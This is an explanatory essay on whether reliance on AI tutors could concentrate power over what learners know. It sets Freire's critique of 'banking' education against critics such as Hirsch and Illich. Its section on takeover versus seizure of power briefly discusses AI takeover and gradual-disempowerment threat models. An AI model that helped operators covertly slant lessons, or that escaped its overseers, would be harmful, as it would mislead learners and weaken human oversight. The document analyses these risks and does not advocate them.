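# Dependence on AI for Learning and the Concentration of Power: Freire's Critique of Education and the Argument That Institutions Are the Real Risk

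## The claim and the terms it uses

Learners, or whole school systems, depend on artificial intelligence (AI) for learning when they need it to learn or teach and have no good substitute. In 2025 and 2026, several educators and writers on AI risk argued that such dependence could concentrate power, a different worry from the more familiar ones about cheating and shallow learning. They reasoned that if a generation can learn only with AI, the firms or governments that control the AI can influence what that generation knows, and people who grew up with it may find it hard to object.

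The fullest short statement of the argument is *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control*, a 2025 Truthout opinion piece by a postdoctoral researcher in the California State University system. The author imagines schools in which a few programs, controlled jointly by firms and government, teach nearly everyone. One software update could then remove an idea from the lessons of millions of students, whereas today thousands of teachers can each refuse an order they think unjust. The author expects the change to be hard to undo because schools that have cut teaching posts to save money cannot quickly rebuild them. The author presents this as a scenario and does not claim that any AI company has yet done such a thing.

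*Epistemic erosion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument. It warns that AI may become the "authorized producer and interpreter of knowledge", and compares this to India, where the priestly Brahmin caste monopolised learning and kept Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, from reading and writing. The parallel is loose, because chatbots make knowledge widely available instead of withholding it, but in both cases people must rely on someone else to interpret the world for them.

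Some of these critics draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, whose *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* attacked a "banking" model of teaching. *AI Literacy* (2026) summarizes this as a model in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students and so keep oppressed people from understanding their condition. Freire wanted teachers and students to work out knowledge together in dialogue. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) extends this idea to people who search for information online.

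### The four links

The argument is a chain:

1. Learners come to need AI in order to learn.
2. A few suppliers provide that AI.
3. Whoever controls a supplier can set the terms on which learners use the AI, and the content they get from it.
4. People who learned this way are less able to contest that control.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old learns history only from one chatbot. When she asks why the American Civil War began, she gets a clear answer in seconds, and she never gets used to working with a textbook or comparing historians who disagree. After three years, she cannot prepare for a history exam without the chatbot. Her school pays for one product, and her family cannot afford another. Then the firm behind it, perhaps under pressure from a state government, changes the chatbot's answer about the war so that slavery goes from the central cause to the fourth in a list of factors. She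 has no other source to compare the new answer with, so when a classmate tells her it is wrong, she checks by asking the same chatbot.

The example is plausible partly because of the form a chatbot's answer takes. Search engines showed people a ranked list of pages, often with competing views and visible sources. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes how a chatbot can compress searching, filtering and explaining into one fluent output, so the user no longer sees which evidence it used or left out. This contrast slightly overstates the difference, since many people never looked past the first search result, though the other results were still on the page for anyone who wanted to check them.

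Each link can hold or fail separately. The girl might use the chatbot every day and still read well enough to manage without it. She might need AI but have twenty interchangeable products, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without relying on the maker. One firm might supply every school in the country while the law forbids it to alter the curriculum. Or she might use a slanted chatbot for three years and end up distrusting it, as some pupils distrust an official textbook.

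The full conclusion needs all four links, so modest doubts about each add up. For illustration, someone who gave each link an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). If one link fails, the rest may still be harmful. A firm that supplies most pupils can influence what they read even if they could all do without it, though pupils who need it cannot easily leave.

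The last link, that AI makes people less able to contest power, has to be tested by comparing them with similar people who learned without it, rather than with ideal citizens. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, another forum essay, describes a model by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate more to AI, their own capacities wither, and resistance becomes steadily harder. The essay accepts this mechanism but objects to the model's starting point, arguing that public understanding and institutions were already weak before AI arrived. It cites a rise in the share of US adults at or below the lowest level of a standard literacy assessment, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Chatbots can hardly explain much of that rise, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

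### Dependence, supplier, institution, concentration of power

Dependence means needing something to reach a goal and having no good substitute for it. A pupil who prefers a chatbot but could learn as well from a library book does not depend on the chatbot. This definition follows a sociological theory that Richard Emerson published in 1962. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) summarizes the theory as the claim that power arises when one actor controls resources that another values and cannot easily get elsewhere.

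A supplier is the firm or public body that provides an AI system and can change how it behaves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a supplier, and an education ministry that ran its own model would be one too. A company that builds a classroom product on another firm's model is also a supplier, though it has less control over how the system behaves.

An institution is a lasting organisation with rules and authority, such as a firm, a ministry or a school system. The term therefore includes any sizeable AI supplier, which could abuse its control over the technology, as well as the courts and school boards that might restrain it.

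Concentration of power means that a few people or organisations gain control over many others, who cannot check or reverse it. A firm with a billion users has great influence, but its power is not concentrated in this sense if rivals, regulators and courts can still discipline it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that anyone who claims that concentration leads to permanent disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

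### Frequent use, loss of skill, and dependence on an owner

AI is now very widely used. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports Alphabet's statement on 28 October that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't meaningfully be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Both also include people who use AI for purposes other than learning.

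There is less data on learning. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that prompts about classwork and homework in the United States peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and stay above 180 million in summer. People of all ages also have up to 70 million conversations a week in which they test what they know. An independent survey of 1,458 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of how this use is spread. It found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork that way, while 21% did some, 23% did a little and 45% did none. The survey is more than a year old, and the shares may well have risen. It also measured how often teenagers used chatbots, not which of them would struggle without one.

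Loss of skill is a separate matter and harder to establish. In HKUST's *The real risk of artificial intelligence is dependency*, Christine Loh describes a take-home midterm that Roberto Serrano, who teaches mathematical economics at Brown University, set after a shooting on campus. The class of 86 averaged 96, compared with a usual range of 65 to 80, and 40 students scored 100. Serrano later found evidence that many had used AI. The average on the in-person final exam was 48. The midterm was clearly a poor measure of what the students knew. It is less clear whether AI had lowered their ability, because the two exams differed, the students were grieving, and there was no comparable class that went without AI.

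A more general finding has the same problem. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) notes that performance tends to decline when learners lose AI assistance, but removing any useful aid would cause some decline. The telling measure is unaided performance, meaning how well learners do once the AI is gone, compared with learners who never had it.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses "overreliance" for a single failure of judgment, such as accepting a wrong answer because it sounds plausible, and "overdependence" for a lasting pattern of letting the machine replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can lead to deskilling. The paper argues that losing speed at mental arithmetic because of calculators may not matter much, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models, by contrast, affect reasoning, writing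 and judgment together, and they still make mistakes.

Using AI also need not lead to overdependence. *Profiles of AI Dependency* (2026) sorted students in the Philippines into groups by their answers to a questionnaire. Those with the strongest academic skills used AI selectively and showed little dependence on it, while the most dependent group scored very low on independent learning. It is unclear whether AI weakened some students or weaker students relied on it more. *The Emancipatory Wager*, an essay on schooling, takes the first view, arguing that ability comes from effortful practice and that pupils who hand their thinking to algorithms become "reliant and vulnerable".

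None of these terms refers to who owns the tool. Someone who cannot do long division without a calculator can use any calculator, so no calculator company has power over that person. But if the history pupil's notes, marked work and assignments were all in one firm's product and she could not move them, she would depend on that firm even if she had kept all her skills. If she had lost her skills but could quickly switch chatbots, she would depend on AI but not on any one firm. A government that could give every supplier the same order would still have power over her, because switching chatbots would not let her avoid the order.

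It is uncertain how many people are tied to one supplier. Rijo cites Comscore figures on American use of seven AI assistants, in which ChatGPT's share of prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Together the two still took 80% of prompts, down from 87%, but the quick shift between them suggests that users are not locked in. New users may account for part of the shift, however, and Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels. Teachers' habits suggest more reliance on one product. Stanford SCALE's *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions* examined more than 150,000 prompts on SchoolAI, a classroom platform, and found that most teachers used a single general chatbot for everything, most often to ask about curriculum content. That habit could become dependence, but the platform also offered these teachers assistants for particular purposes.

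### How a supplier sets the behaviour of an AI tutor

An AI tutor is a program that teaches through conversation. It explains, sets questions, responds to answers and adjusts to the learner. Most current AI tutors run on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* gives the examples of a personalised maths coach and an AI avatar of a well-known professor that teaches entire classes in several languages at a Korean university. Many pupils use a general chatbot as their tutor.

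A model's behaviour first takes shape in training. The supplier chooses a body of text, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts that text well. In a further round, people or other models judge sample answers, and the supplier adjusts the parameters to make the answers it prefers more likely. This round produces much of the model's tone, its tendency to refuse some requests, and what it presents as a balanced answer. Training is slow, expensive and hard to inspect, because nobody can tell how a model will describe a subject such as the Civil War by reading its billions of parameters directly.

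Standing instructions are much easier to change. They are ordinary text that the supplier places before every conversation, usually where the pupil cannot see it. They might require the tutor to give hints before solutions, or to present a certain question as disputed. A school or software company can often add its own instructions, and the supplier can rewrite its instructions for all users within minutes.

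Filters are separate checks on a model's inputs and outputs. A filter may block a pupil's question before it reaches the model, or replace an answer before it reaches the pupil. Filters are blunt, but they work even when training and instructions fail to produce the behaviour the supplier wants.

These methods differ in how easily a student could notice them. The Truthout piece opens in a classroom in 2030, where a student asks an AI instructor about critical race theory, a body of scholarship on racism in law and institutions. The instructor first refuses because the subject is banned, then, when pressed, calls the theory a dangerous Marxist ideology. A filter could produce the refusal, and the student would at least know that something was missing. Training or standing instructions could produce the hostile description, and the student might take a milder version for an ordinary answer.

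Suppliers do not have perfect control over their models. OpenAI marketed ChatGPT's "study mode" as a tutor that would refuse to give direct answers, but Leon Furze, an educator who writes about AI ethics, says in *Teaching AI Ethics 2026* that it often failed to work as advertised. A firm that cannot reliably stop a tutor from giving direct answers might also struggle to keep it to an official line on history. Controlling the terms of use would be easier, because they don't depend on how the model behaves. On 9 October 2026 Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, and Rijo reports that its help pages gave no reason.

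Control over a tutor's content raises the question of who decides what counts as legitimate knowledge and who answers for its effects. A group of academics raised this question in The Irish Times (2025), fearing that the decision is passing from researchers and teachers to large education technology companies. Ministries and textbook publishers have long made such decisions too, but AI lets a supplier revise the material more quickly and give two pupils different versions that neither can compare with a printed page.

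### Takeover by AI and seizure of power by people

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people running them, whereas in a seizure of power, people use AI to gain control. The argument about learning mainly concerns seizures of power. When the history chatbot plays down slavery, it is working as its operators intend, so making AI more obedient to its operators would not help the pupil. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such cases as a separate subject, since AI can change power relations among people without acting independently. It is disputed whether this makes institutions, rather than machines, the real danger.

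The Truthout article uses a point from Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, to explain why obedient machines might matter so much. The dictatorships of Mussolini and Stalin needed "henchmen, and their henchmen", a long chain of people who each had to cooperate. If machines did the teaching, a few engineers could replace that whole chain. Engineers can refuse or leak orders, as teachers can, but there would be far fewer people whose refusal mattered.

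Learners could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Epistemic erosion* stresses that the risk it describes needs no bad actor, since people may let AI decide what is worth knowing simply because it does this well. AI suppliers would then hold influence they had not planned to acquire, and whoever controlled them later could use it. Spreading AI among many more people may not solve this, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, powerful systems may be harder to monitor and govern when many people have them.

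## Freire's account of education as a means of control

Paulo Freire (1921–1997) taught adults to read in the poor north-east of Brazil until a military coup in 1964 drove him into exile. He wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* in Chile a few years later. Critics of AI in schools use his explanation of how teaching can leave people less able to contest power. In his account, this effect depends mainly on what students do all day and much less on whether the lesson is true, so it can occur without anyone lying to them.

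### The banking model

*Chapter 2 from Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (Freire, 2009), a reprint of the book's best-known chapter, opens with a teacher who talks and students who listen. The students learn to repeat that four times four is sixteen and that the capital of the Brazilian state of Pará is Belém. Both statements are correct, but Freire objects that students can recite them without understanding what multiplication does, or what Belém means for Pará and Pará for Brazil. He calls this the banking model of education, in which the teacher deposits information and students store it and repeat it on request.

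He sets out the relationship in ten pairs of roles, paraphrased here:

| The teacher | The students |
|---|---|
| teaches | receive teaching |
| knows everything | know nothing |
| thinks | are what the teacher thinks about |
| talks | listen meekly |
| disciplines | submit to discipline |
| chooses and enforces the choice | comply |
| acts | have the illusion of acting, through the teacher |
| picks the content of the course | adapt to it, without having had a say |
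| confuses the authority of knowledge with the authority of the job | find that authority set against their freedom |
| is the subject of the process | are its objects |

Freire had given a shorter version in lectures in Santiago in May 1967, published in English as *The Role of Education in Humanization* (2026). There he listed six pairs and likened the student to a box that the educator gradually fills. He later added others, including the pair about the illusion of acting, which matters a good deal for his politics. The translators note that Freire's Portuguese word for the learner, *educando*, covers anyone who is learning, in school or out of it. He meant the model to fit a farm adviser or a literacy campaign as well as a classroom.

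Some of the pairs describe almost any school. Adults have to choose what six-year-olds study, for example. The list works best as a description of an extreme, and Freire did not try to count how many classrooms came close to it.

### Why banking teaches people to adapt

Freire's argument starts from a theory of the mind. He thought banking teachers treat consciousness as an empty space that pieces of the world enter and fill. He instead followed phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre, who studied experience from the first-person point of view and held that consciousness is always directed at something. Freire gives the example of a coffee cup on a desk, which a person can be aware of without it being inside them. On this view, learning is something a person does towards the world, and nobody else can do it for them.

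A teacher who sees students as containers will see the job as controlling what goes into them. The students work at storing what they are given and get little practice in asking why things are as they are, or how one fact bears on another. Since they never see anyone make or revise an account of the world, they come to regard both the account and the world as fixed. People who think an arrangement is fixed have no reason to try to change it, so it makes sense for them to fit in. Freire adds that this suits those who benefit from the arrangement, because their peace depends on how well others fit the world they have made, "and how little they question it".

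Freire's examples are small and rather sarcastic. In one, an adult literacy primer teaches farm workers that Roger gave green grass to the rabbit and not to the goat, without mentioning who owns the grass. In another, professors "help" their students by telling them to read a book from page 10 to page 15.

Education can work as a means of control without anyone planning it. Freire writes of countless well-meaning "bank-clerk" teachers who do not realise what their methods do. But if nobody intends the effect, its benefit to rulers does not explain why schools teach this way. Rulers might welcome passive citizens without having done anything to produce them. Schools may lecture because it is cheap, since one adult can teach forty children and an examiner can mark the results quickly.

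Freire also did not think the method fully succeeds. The deposits contain contradictions, and students may eventually notice them. A boy who reads at school that hard work brings prosperity may question it if his parents work hard and stay poor. Freire argued that banking can inhibit people's power to question but "cannot completely destroy" it. Using his theory to argue that control through teaching would be permanent therefore goes further than he did.

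Freire also held that revolutionaries may not use banking methods, even temporarily, because liberation is not "another deposit to be made in men". By this standard, the pupil who learns all her history from one chatbot has much the same problem even if the firm is honest, every answer is correct, and nobody moves slavery down the list of causes.

### Massification, aid and expert advice

Freire says little in the chapter on banking about how a whole society becomes easy to control. He had addressed that in two essays from the late 1960s, published together in English as *Education for Critical Consciousness* (1973). In that book he describes several stages of consciousness, which he drew from Brazil's recent history.

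At the stage Freire calls semi-intransitive, people are concerned with little beyond survival. They attribute a bad harvest or a child's death to God or fate because they cannot see or affect the causes. As industry and cities grow, people become interested in public questions, and their consciousness becomes transitive but naive. They oversimplify problems, long for the past, and argue by polemic. At the next stage, critical consciousness, they look for causes, test what they find, and are willing to revise it. Freire thought economic change could bring about the first shift more or less by itself, but that the move from naive to critical consciousness required a particular kind of education.

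Without that education, people at the naive stage can instead undergo what Freire calls massification. A massified public has entered political life. Its members vote, hold opinions and believe they are choosing freely, but an elite steers them. In the banking chapter, Freire describes a similar illusion of acting among the followers of charismatic leaders, who feel active because they identify with somebody who acts.

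It is hard to tell a massified voter from one who has thought about the issue and agrees with the elite, because both vote the same way. Freire's description of critical consciousness suggests testing whether the person can give reasons, check them and change position when those reasons fail. The test is workable, but Freire did not turn it into a measurement, so his claims about how many Brazilians stood at each stage remain an interpretation of history.

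He traced the weakness to the colonial period. Portuguese Brazil consisted largely of great estates worked by slaves, where the owner had absolute authority and everyone else needed his protection. People had almost no practice in running a town or settling disputes among themselves. This produced what he called "habits of domination and dependence", which outlasted the colony and left Brazilians with little experience of democracy even once they had democratic institutions.

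Freire thought modern welfare could keep those habits alive. *Assistencialismo*, which his translators render as "assistencialism", is aid that treats the symptoms of poverty and gives the recipients no part in deciding anything. He objected to the passivity it teaches. In *The Politics of Education* (Freire, 1985), he calls such measures "aspirin practices", which ease pain and leave the social structure as it was. This criticism is fair when a charity never asks people what they need, but it is weaker as a general claim about welfare. Hungry people have little time for politics, and a family with a secure income may be more willing to argue with a landlord. Freire does not compare communities with and without aid to show whether aid makes people more or less passive overall.

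*Extension or Communication*, the second essay in the 1973 book, is about experts. Chile was breaking up its large estates, and the government sent agronomists to teach modern farming to the peasants who took them over. This work was usually called "extension", which Freire thought implied that somebody who has knowledge extends it to somebody who has none. He objected even when the new technique was better than the old one. A way of planting or treating animals is tied to beliefs about weather, illness and luck, and an adviser who replaces the technique without discussing the beliefs is practising what Freire called cultural invasion. The peasants may comply, but they will not be able to adapt the new method when conditions change and will have to ask again.

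Agronomists replied that the country needed food now and that dialogue was slow. Freire answered that dialogue was not wasted time, because methods that people did not understand would fail later. Researchers could test this prediction about farming by comparing villages, but Freire argued for it from principle and from his experience in the field.

### Dependent societies and silence

In *Cultural Action for Freedom*, two essays from 1970, Freire extended the argument to relations between countries. He used "dependence" roughly as Latin American economists of the time did, to describe a country whose main economic decisions come from abroad. He held that a dependent society is silent, in that its elite repeats what it hears from the foreign centre and its poor repeat or obey the elite. Freire wanted cultural action to break this "culture of silence".

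*Ação Cultural para a Liberdade*, the Portuguese collection that contains these essays, adds that a rich country can keep a poorer one dependent by helping it. The rich country modernises the poorer country's structures on its own model, the poorer country follows, and the decisions still come from outside. By that reasoning, a school system with excellent foreign equipment could be more dependent than one with only blackboards. Freire's general statement leaves open who can change the equipment and whether the schools could manage without it, and the answer depends on both.

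The same essay includes accounts from people who had lived in silence. Freire's team asked a Chilean peasant who had just learned to read why he had not learned before the land reform. He said that he and his companions had not even thought then. "We lived under orders", he explained, and they had nothing to say. Another man saw no reason to read while the owner gave all the instructions. After the reform he was responsible for repairing the tools of the *asentamiento*, a settlement where peasants farmed an expropriated estate, and he had to buy parts in Santiago. He used to get lost there and was afraid of being cheated.

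These statements support Freire's view that the men had no use for reading while someone else made every decision. Their earlier silence did not come from stupidity or bad lessons. But the land reform came before the teaching and gave them a reason to read, so the testimony cannot show how much of their new confidence came from the culture circle and how much from no longer having a landlord. Freire would probably not have minded, since he insisted that no teaching could liberate people while the social structure stayed the same.

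### A culture-circle lesson

Freire instead wanted a dialogue he called problem-posing education, which starts from a situation in the learners' own lives. In the adult literacy courses, this took place in a "culture circle", a group with a coordinator.

Much of the work came before the first meeting. Investigators listened to people in the district and noted the words they used. The team then picked about seventeen of these as "generative words", which had to matter locally and together cover the sounds of Portuguese, from easy to hard. *Ação Cultural para a Liberdade* recommends starting with a word of three syllables because it gives beginners more to recombine. For each word, an artist drew a familiar scene, which Freire called a codification.

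*Favela*, the Brazilian word for a slum, was one such word. A lesson on it in a slum would go roughly like this:

1. The coordinator shows a picture of a slum and asks what people see. They describe shacks, a path, a woman carrying water.
2. The coordinator asks why it looks like that. The talk moves to rent, wages and illness, and to why the city has laid no pipes there. Freire calls this going from the surface structure of the picture to its deep structure.
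3. The word *favela* appears under the picture, then by itself, then in pieces: *fa-ve-la*.
4. The coordinator shows the family of each syllable: *fa, fe, fi, fo, fu*, then *va, ve, vi, vo, vu*, then *la, le, li, lo, lu*.
5. The learners combine the pieces into words of their own. They might find *vela* (candle), *fila* (queue), *luva* (glove) or *fala* (speech).

In Brazil the circles began with pictures and no words, to get people talking about the difference between nature and what human beings make. Many were surprised to hear that a peasant who digs a well has made culture. Freire recounts a similar discussion in Chile, in which a peasant said that without man there is no world. The educator asked whether there would still be a world if everybody died but the trees, birds and stars remained. The peasant said no, because there would be nobody to say that it was one. Freire was delighted,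 since Sartre had made much the same point, and he used the story to show that someone who was ignorant by banking standards could do philosophy. Less successful discussions may have gone unrecorded.

In parts of Chile, peasants also wrote outside the meetings, using their farm tools to scratch words into the dirt paths on their way to work. A sociologist on the team called them "sowers of words."

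### Angicos, 1963

The best-known trial took place in Angicos, a small town in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, between January and early April 1963. University students ran the circles, which the state government funded with money from the Alliance for Progress, an American aid programme President Kennedy had launched partly to keep Latin America from following Cuba. About 380 adults enrolled, and the organisers reported that some 300 learned to read and write in forty hours of lessons. On the final tests the group averaged 70% for literacy and 87% for what the organisers called politicisation. President João Goulart attended the last session.

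The result was encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The people who ran the course also ran the tests. They did not compare the learners with adults who spent forty hours on a conventional primer. This matters because Portuguese spelling is fairly regular, and motivated adults can learn to decode it quickly with many methods. The learners had volunteered, and the reported successes exclude those who dropped out. A test at the end of a course is also weak evidence of who was still reading two years later.

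The politicisation score records answers to questions, which are not enough to show conscientização as Freire defined it. He wrote that it requires conscious action by the oppressed in their struggle for liberation, and he warned that unveiling reality does not automatically lead anyone to change it. Angicos therefore provides some evidence that his method teaches reading, but almost none about whether it produces critical consciousness in his sense.

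Brazil in effect denied the vote to illiterate people from the 1880s until 1985. In 1960 about two in five Brazilians over fourteen could not read, so Freire's forty-hour literacy course could create voters faster than anything else the government had. Goulart's government launched a national programme in January 1964, with plans for some 20,000 culture circles and about two million learners. The army overthrew him around 1 April. Within two weeks the new government had cancelled the programme, and it later jailed Freire for about seventy days.

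The coup fits Freire's theory, and his admirers often treat it as proof, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Freire later wrote in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* that no oppressive order could permit the oppressed to begin to ask why, and Brazil's had just forbidden it. But two million new voters, most of them poor, would have alarmed the same landowners and generals even if those voters had all learned from the primer about the goat and the rabbit. The officers also had many other grievances against Goulart, including inflation, land reform and indiscipline in the ranks. And before the coup, a state governor and the United States government had paid for the circles, though Freire's theory does not lead us to expect ruling elites to do this. These funders may have wanted the votes or a showpiece against communism, or they may not have looked closely at the lessons.

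### Do learners need knowledge before they can criticise?

Freire wrote that the more students work at storing deposits, the less they develop critical consciousness. This claim ought to be testable, and many cognitive psychologists would expect something close to the opposite.

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the psychological case for explicit instruction in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). Working memory, where people handle new information, holds only a few items at once and loses them within seconds. Long-term memory holds far more, and experts think well because they can draw on thousands of patterns stored there. A novice who has to discover a solution uses most of their working memory on the search and has little left for learning from it. Novices in algebra, for example, tend to learn more from studying worked examples than from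 solving the equivalent problems unaided. The paper criticizes discovery learning and related methods and does not discuss Freire's circles, but if its argument is right, a teacher who withholds explanations out of respect for students may be keeping them ignorant.

E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar who campaigned for a common curriculum, made the political version of the argument in *The Schools We Need and Why We Don't Have Them* (1996). He contrasted Freire with Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist whom Mussolini imprisoned. Gramsci wanted working-class children to have grammar, facts and hard drill, because the children of the rich would get these at home anyway and use them to keep ruling. Hirsch also relied on reading experiments. In one from 1988, Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave 64 pupils aged about thirteen a passage describing part of a baseball game. Poor readers who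 knew baseball understood and remembered more of it than good readers who did not. If comprehension depends on background knowledge, then criticism, which requires comprehension, presumably does too.

Freire's defenders usually point out that he never told teachers to keep quiet, and his texts support this. In *Ação Cultural para a Liberdade*, he writes that the educator cannot avoid giving information at certain moments, because knowing is not guessing. But some questioning of the subject should precede and accompany the information. His responsible educator therefore has to know more than the ordinary lecturer, who can repeat a book without having understood it.

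I think the lesson itself provides a better defence. The adults in a culture circle knew slums well but were new to reading. The team let them discuss the slum openly but gave them highly structured instruction in the letters, using words that specialists had chosen in advance and graded by difficulty. That is close to what Kirschner, Sweller and Clark would recommend, since they accept that the advantage of guidance fades once learners know a subject well. But the open discussion relied on what the adults already knew, which limits where the method works. A thirteen-year-old studying the American Civil War has no comparable experience, and a discussion of why the war began will not get far until somebody tells her a good deal about it.

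The baseball experiment does not refute all of Freire's claim. It measured how well pupils understood a passage that none of them had reason to dispute. A pupil may know enough to see that a teacher is wrong but be unwilling to say so, and schools can supply the knowledge while punishing the objection. A proper test would have a teacher give two groups the same facts, one through lecture and recitation and the other through argument, and then assert something false. If the recitation group knew just as much but objected less often, Freire would be right about the effect of the method. If it objected as often, or more often because it had learned the facts better, Hirsch would have the stronger case. Angicos had no second group, so its results cannot show which of them is right.

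### Whose idea of freedom?

C. A. Bowers, an American writer on education and ecology, also criticized Freire, first in a 1983 article and later in *Re-thinking Freire* (2005), which he edited with Frédérique Apffel-Marglin. He argued that Freire assumes people become fully human by standing back from their inherited way of life, questioning it and remaking the world, which Bowers regarded as a modern Western ideal. Many communities pass on knowledge of crops, water and obligations that works because each generation does not start by doubting it. An educator who teaches them to see tradition as an obstacle is carrying out the cultural invasion that Freire condemned.

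Much in Freire's work supports the charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paulo Freire (1921—1997)* lists first among his theses that every person has an "ontological vocation" to become more human. This calling is part of human nature, so people have it whether or not they know of it. Freire also divided consciousness into stages and placed his own kind of consciousness at the top.

Freire saw the danger of educators imposing their own culture on learners. In *Ação Cultural para a Liberdade* he describes the dances, jokes, beliefs and ways of walking of slum dwellers as a wall behind which they protect themselves from the dominant culture. He considers intellectuals who arrive without understanding this to be invaders too, and calls what they do "revolutionary colonialism". A defender can add that the learners wanted to read. The man who was afraid of being cheated in Santiago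 had his own reason to learn, which did not depend on Western theory. Traditions are also not always shared wisdom, since obeying the owner was traditional on the Chilean estates.

Freire's treatment of people who disagreed with him is more troubling. In Chile, learners generally refused the preliminary pictures about nature and culture and demanded to start on words at once. The educators gave in on the timetable but kept the agenda, moving the same discussion into the word lessons. Freire comments that what matters is that the analysis takes place, early or late. In other circles, people denied that a picture showed their own lives. Freire writes that they rejected it precisely because it did, and compares them to a patient in psychotherapy who will not face the source of the pain. He says the refusal goes away once they take up revolutionary political action.

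Freire may have been right about some of the learners. It is painful to look at a drawing of one's own shack while a university student asks questions about it. But if both agreement and refusal show that the picture is accurate, nothing the learners say can count against the educator, who is again treated as the one who knows. The same problem arises for anyone who uses Freire to argue that contented users of a technology are massified. Their contentment cannot be the evidence, so one would have to find out whether they can give reasons for relying on the technology and whether they notice when it misleads them.

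## Freire on machines, and his followers on AI

Freire did not blame machines for the passivity he described. He used the newest equipment he could get and spent public money on it. For the literacy programme in Brazil, his team imported slide projectors from Poland at $13 each, according to his own account as cited in *Paulo Freire and Ivan Illich* (Kahn and Kellner, 2007), though he later gave the price as $2.50. He bought 35,000 of them, at a total cost of between about $90,000 and $455,000. The coordinators projected ten scenes by the artist Francisco Brennand onto the walls of peasants' homes. The learners finished by discussing the last scene, which showed a culture circle in session, like their own.

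Freire said he objected to how people used the media, not to the media themselves. He was harsher about high technology in general, which he thought could train people to behave like specialised machine parts, but he still did not want to reject the machine. The answer, he wrote, lay "in the humanization of man", which gives little guidance to someone deciding what to buy for a school. *Tecnologias e educação* (Adams, 2022) collects what Freire wrote about technology in 15 of his books, and the advice there is more practical. People should neither demonise nor worship technology, and they should ask whom it serves. Freire also held that a country should not import techniques without remaking them for its own conditions.

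The distinction between a machine and its use works well for a projector. Once Freire's team owned one, they chose the slides, and the Polish factory that made it could not change them. A teacher who gives a class a chatbot has much less control, because the supplier can change its answers overnight. Anyone who applies Freire's remark about the media to AI therefore has to say whose use they mean.

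### School computers in São Paulo

Freire was São Paulo's education secretary from 1989 to 1991, under Mayor Luiza Erundina. His department set up a Central Laboratory for Educational Informatics and invested in 825 microcomputers, along with televisions, tape recorders and more slide projectors. He wanted to narrow the gap between what rich and poor people knew, but 825 computers were only a start for a school system with several hundred thousand pupils.

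Coelho writes in *Entre campos, indivíduos e pedagogias* that São Paulo's school computing project, Gênese, began in 1989. The Secretaria Municipal de Educação de São Paulo dates the notice that launched it to 12 December. According to *The process of educational informatics curriculum construction in São Paulo municipal schools*, a University of São Paulo dissertation, the project's activities centred on Logo, a programming language in which children typically draw shapes by writing commands that move a "turtle" around the screen.

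Seymour Papert, the best-known creator of the programming language Logo, debated Freire in the late 1980s and argued that computers would bring about the end of schools. Freire disagreed. He thought computers were valuable for teaching and here to stay, but that they wouldn't by themselves make pupils use them critically. His schools then adopted Logo anyway. It suited Freire's ideas rather well because the child instructs the computer, an arrangement that AI tutors usually reverse.

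Freire thought it undemocratic that most people could neither build a computer nor alter its software. He criticised the greed of multinationals that wanted to sell computers to Brazilian schools, and he feared that advanced equipment would again favour people who already had the most. Kahn and Kellner give a partial counterexample. Lennox, a poor and largely Latino school district in Los Angeles County, won grants and worked with Apple until it had more technology than wealthy Beverly Hills. But Apple's system also let administrators and parents follow each pupil's progress in real time, which Kahn and Kellner thought could turn into surveillance.

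Gênese lasted until 1992, when Erundina's term ended. The dissertation describes 1993 to 2000 as a period of standardisation, with a 1994 decree that regulated school computing. Freire could decide what schools did with computers because he held office, and later officials had the same power.

### Illich's case against the school

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, thought Freire was wrong to try to rescue schools. The two had been close. Illich tried to get Freire out of jail in 1964 and hosted him for two summers at his centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico. By the late 1970s they openly disagreed about whether people needed schools at all and about the role of conscientização in teaching.

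In *Deschooling Society*, Illich argued that schools implicitly teach students that learning comes from being taught. People who accept this come to distrust what they have learned on their own, and they ask for more courses and certificates. Illich later extended the criticism from schools to education itself, which he defined as "learning under the assumption of scarcity". He meant that education treats knowledge as a scarce good that professionals hand out, although people have always known many things without them.

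By this reasoning, better teaching does not solve the problem, because even a gifted coordinator of a culture circle may persuade peasants that they need a coordinator to understand their own lives. Freire, however, thought teaching made people dependent when it gave them no part in making knowledge, so he wanted to change what happened in the classroom. He told the educator Moacir Gadotti that his team had not come to São Paulo's education department to watch schools die.

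Each had a point that the other tended to neglect. Illich could explain how a patient, truthful tutor might still leave someone unable to learn alone. But the lack of schooling had hardly made the Chilean peasant who got lost buying parts in Santiago independent. People who can already read, and who know others who can teach them, are best able to do without schools.

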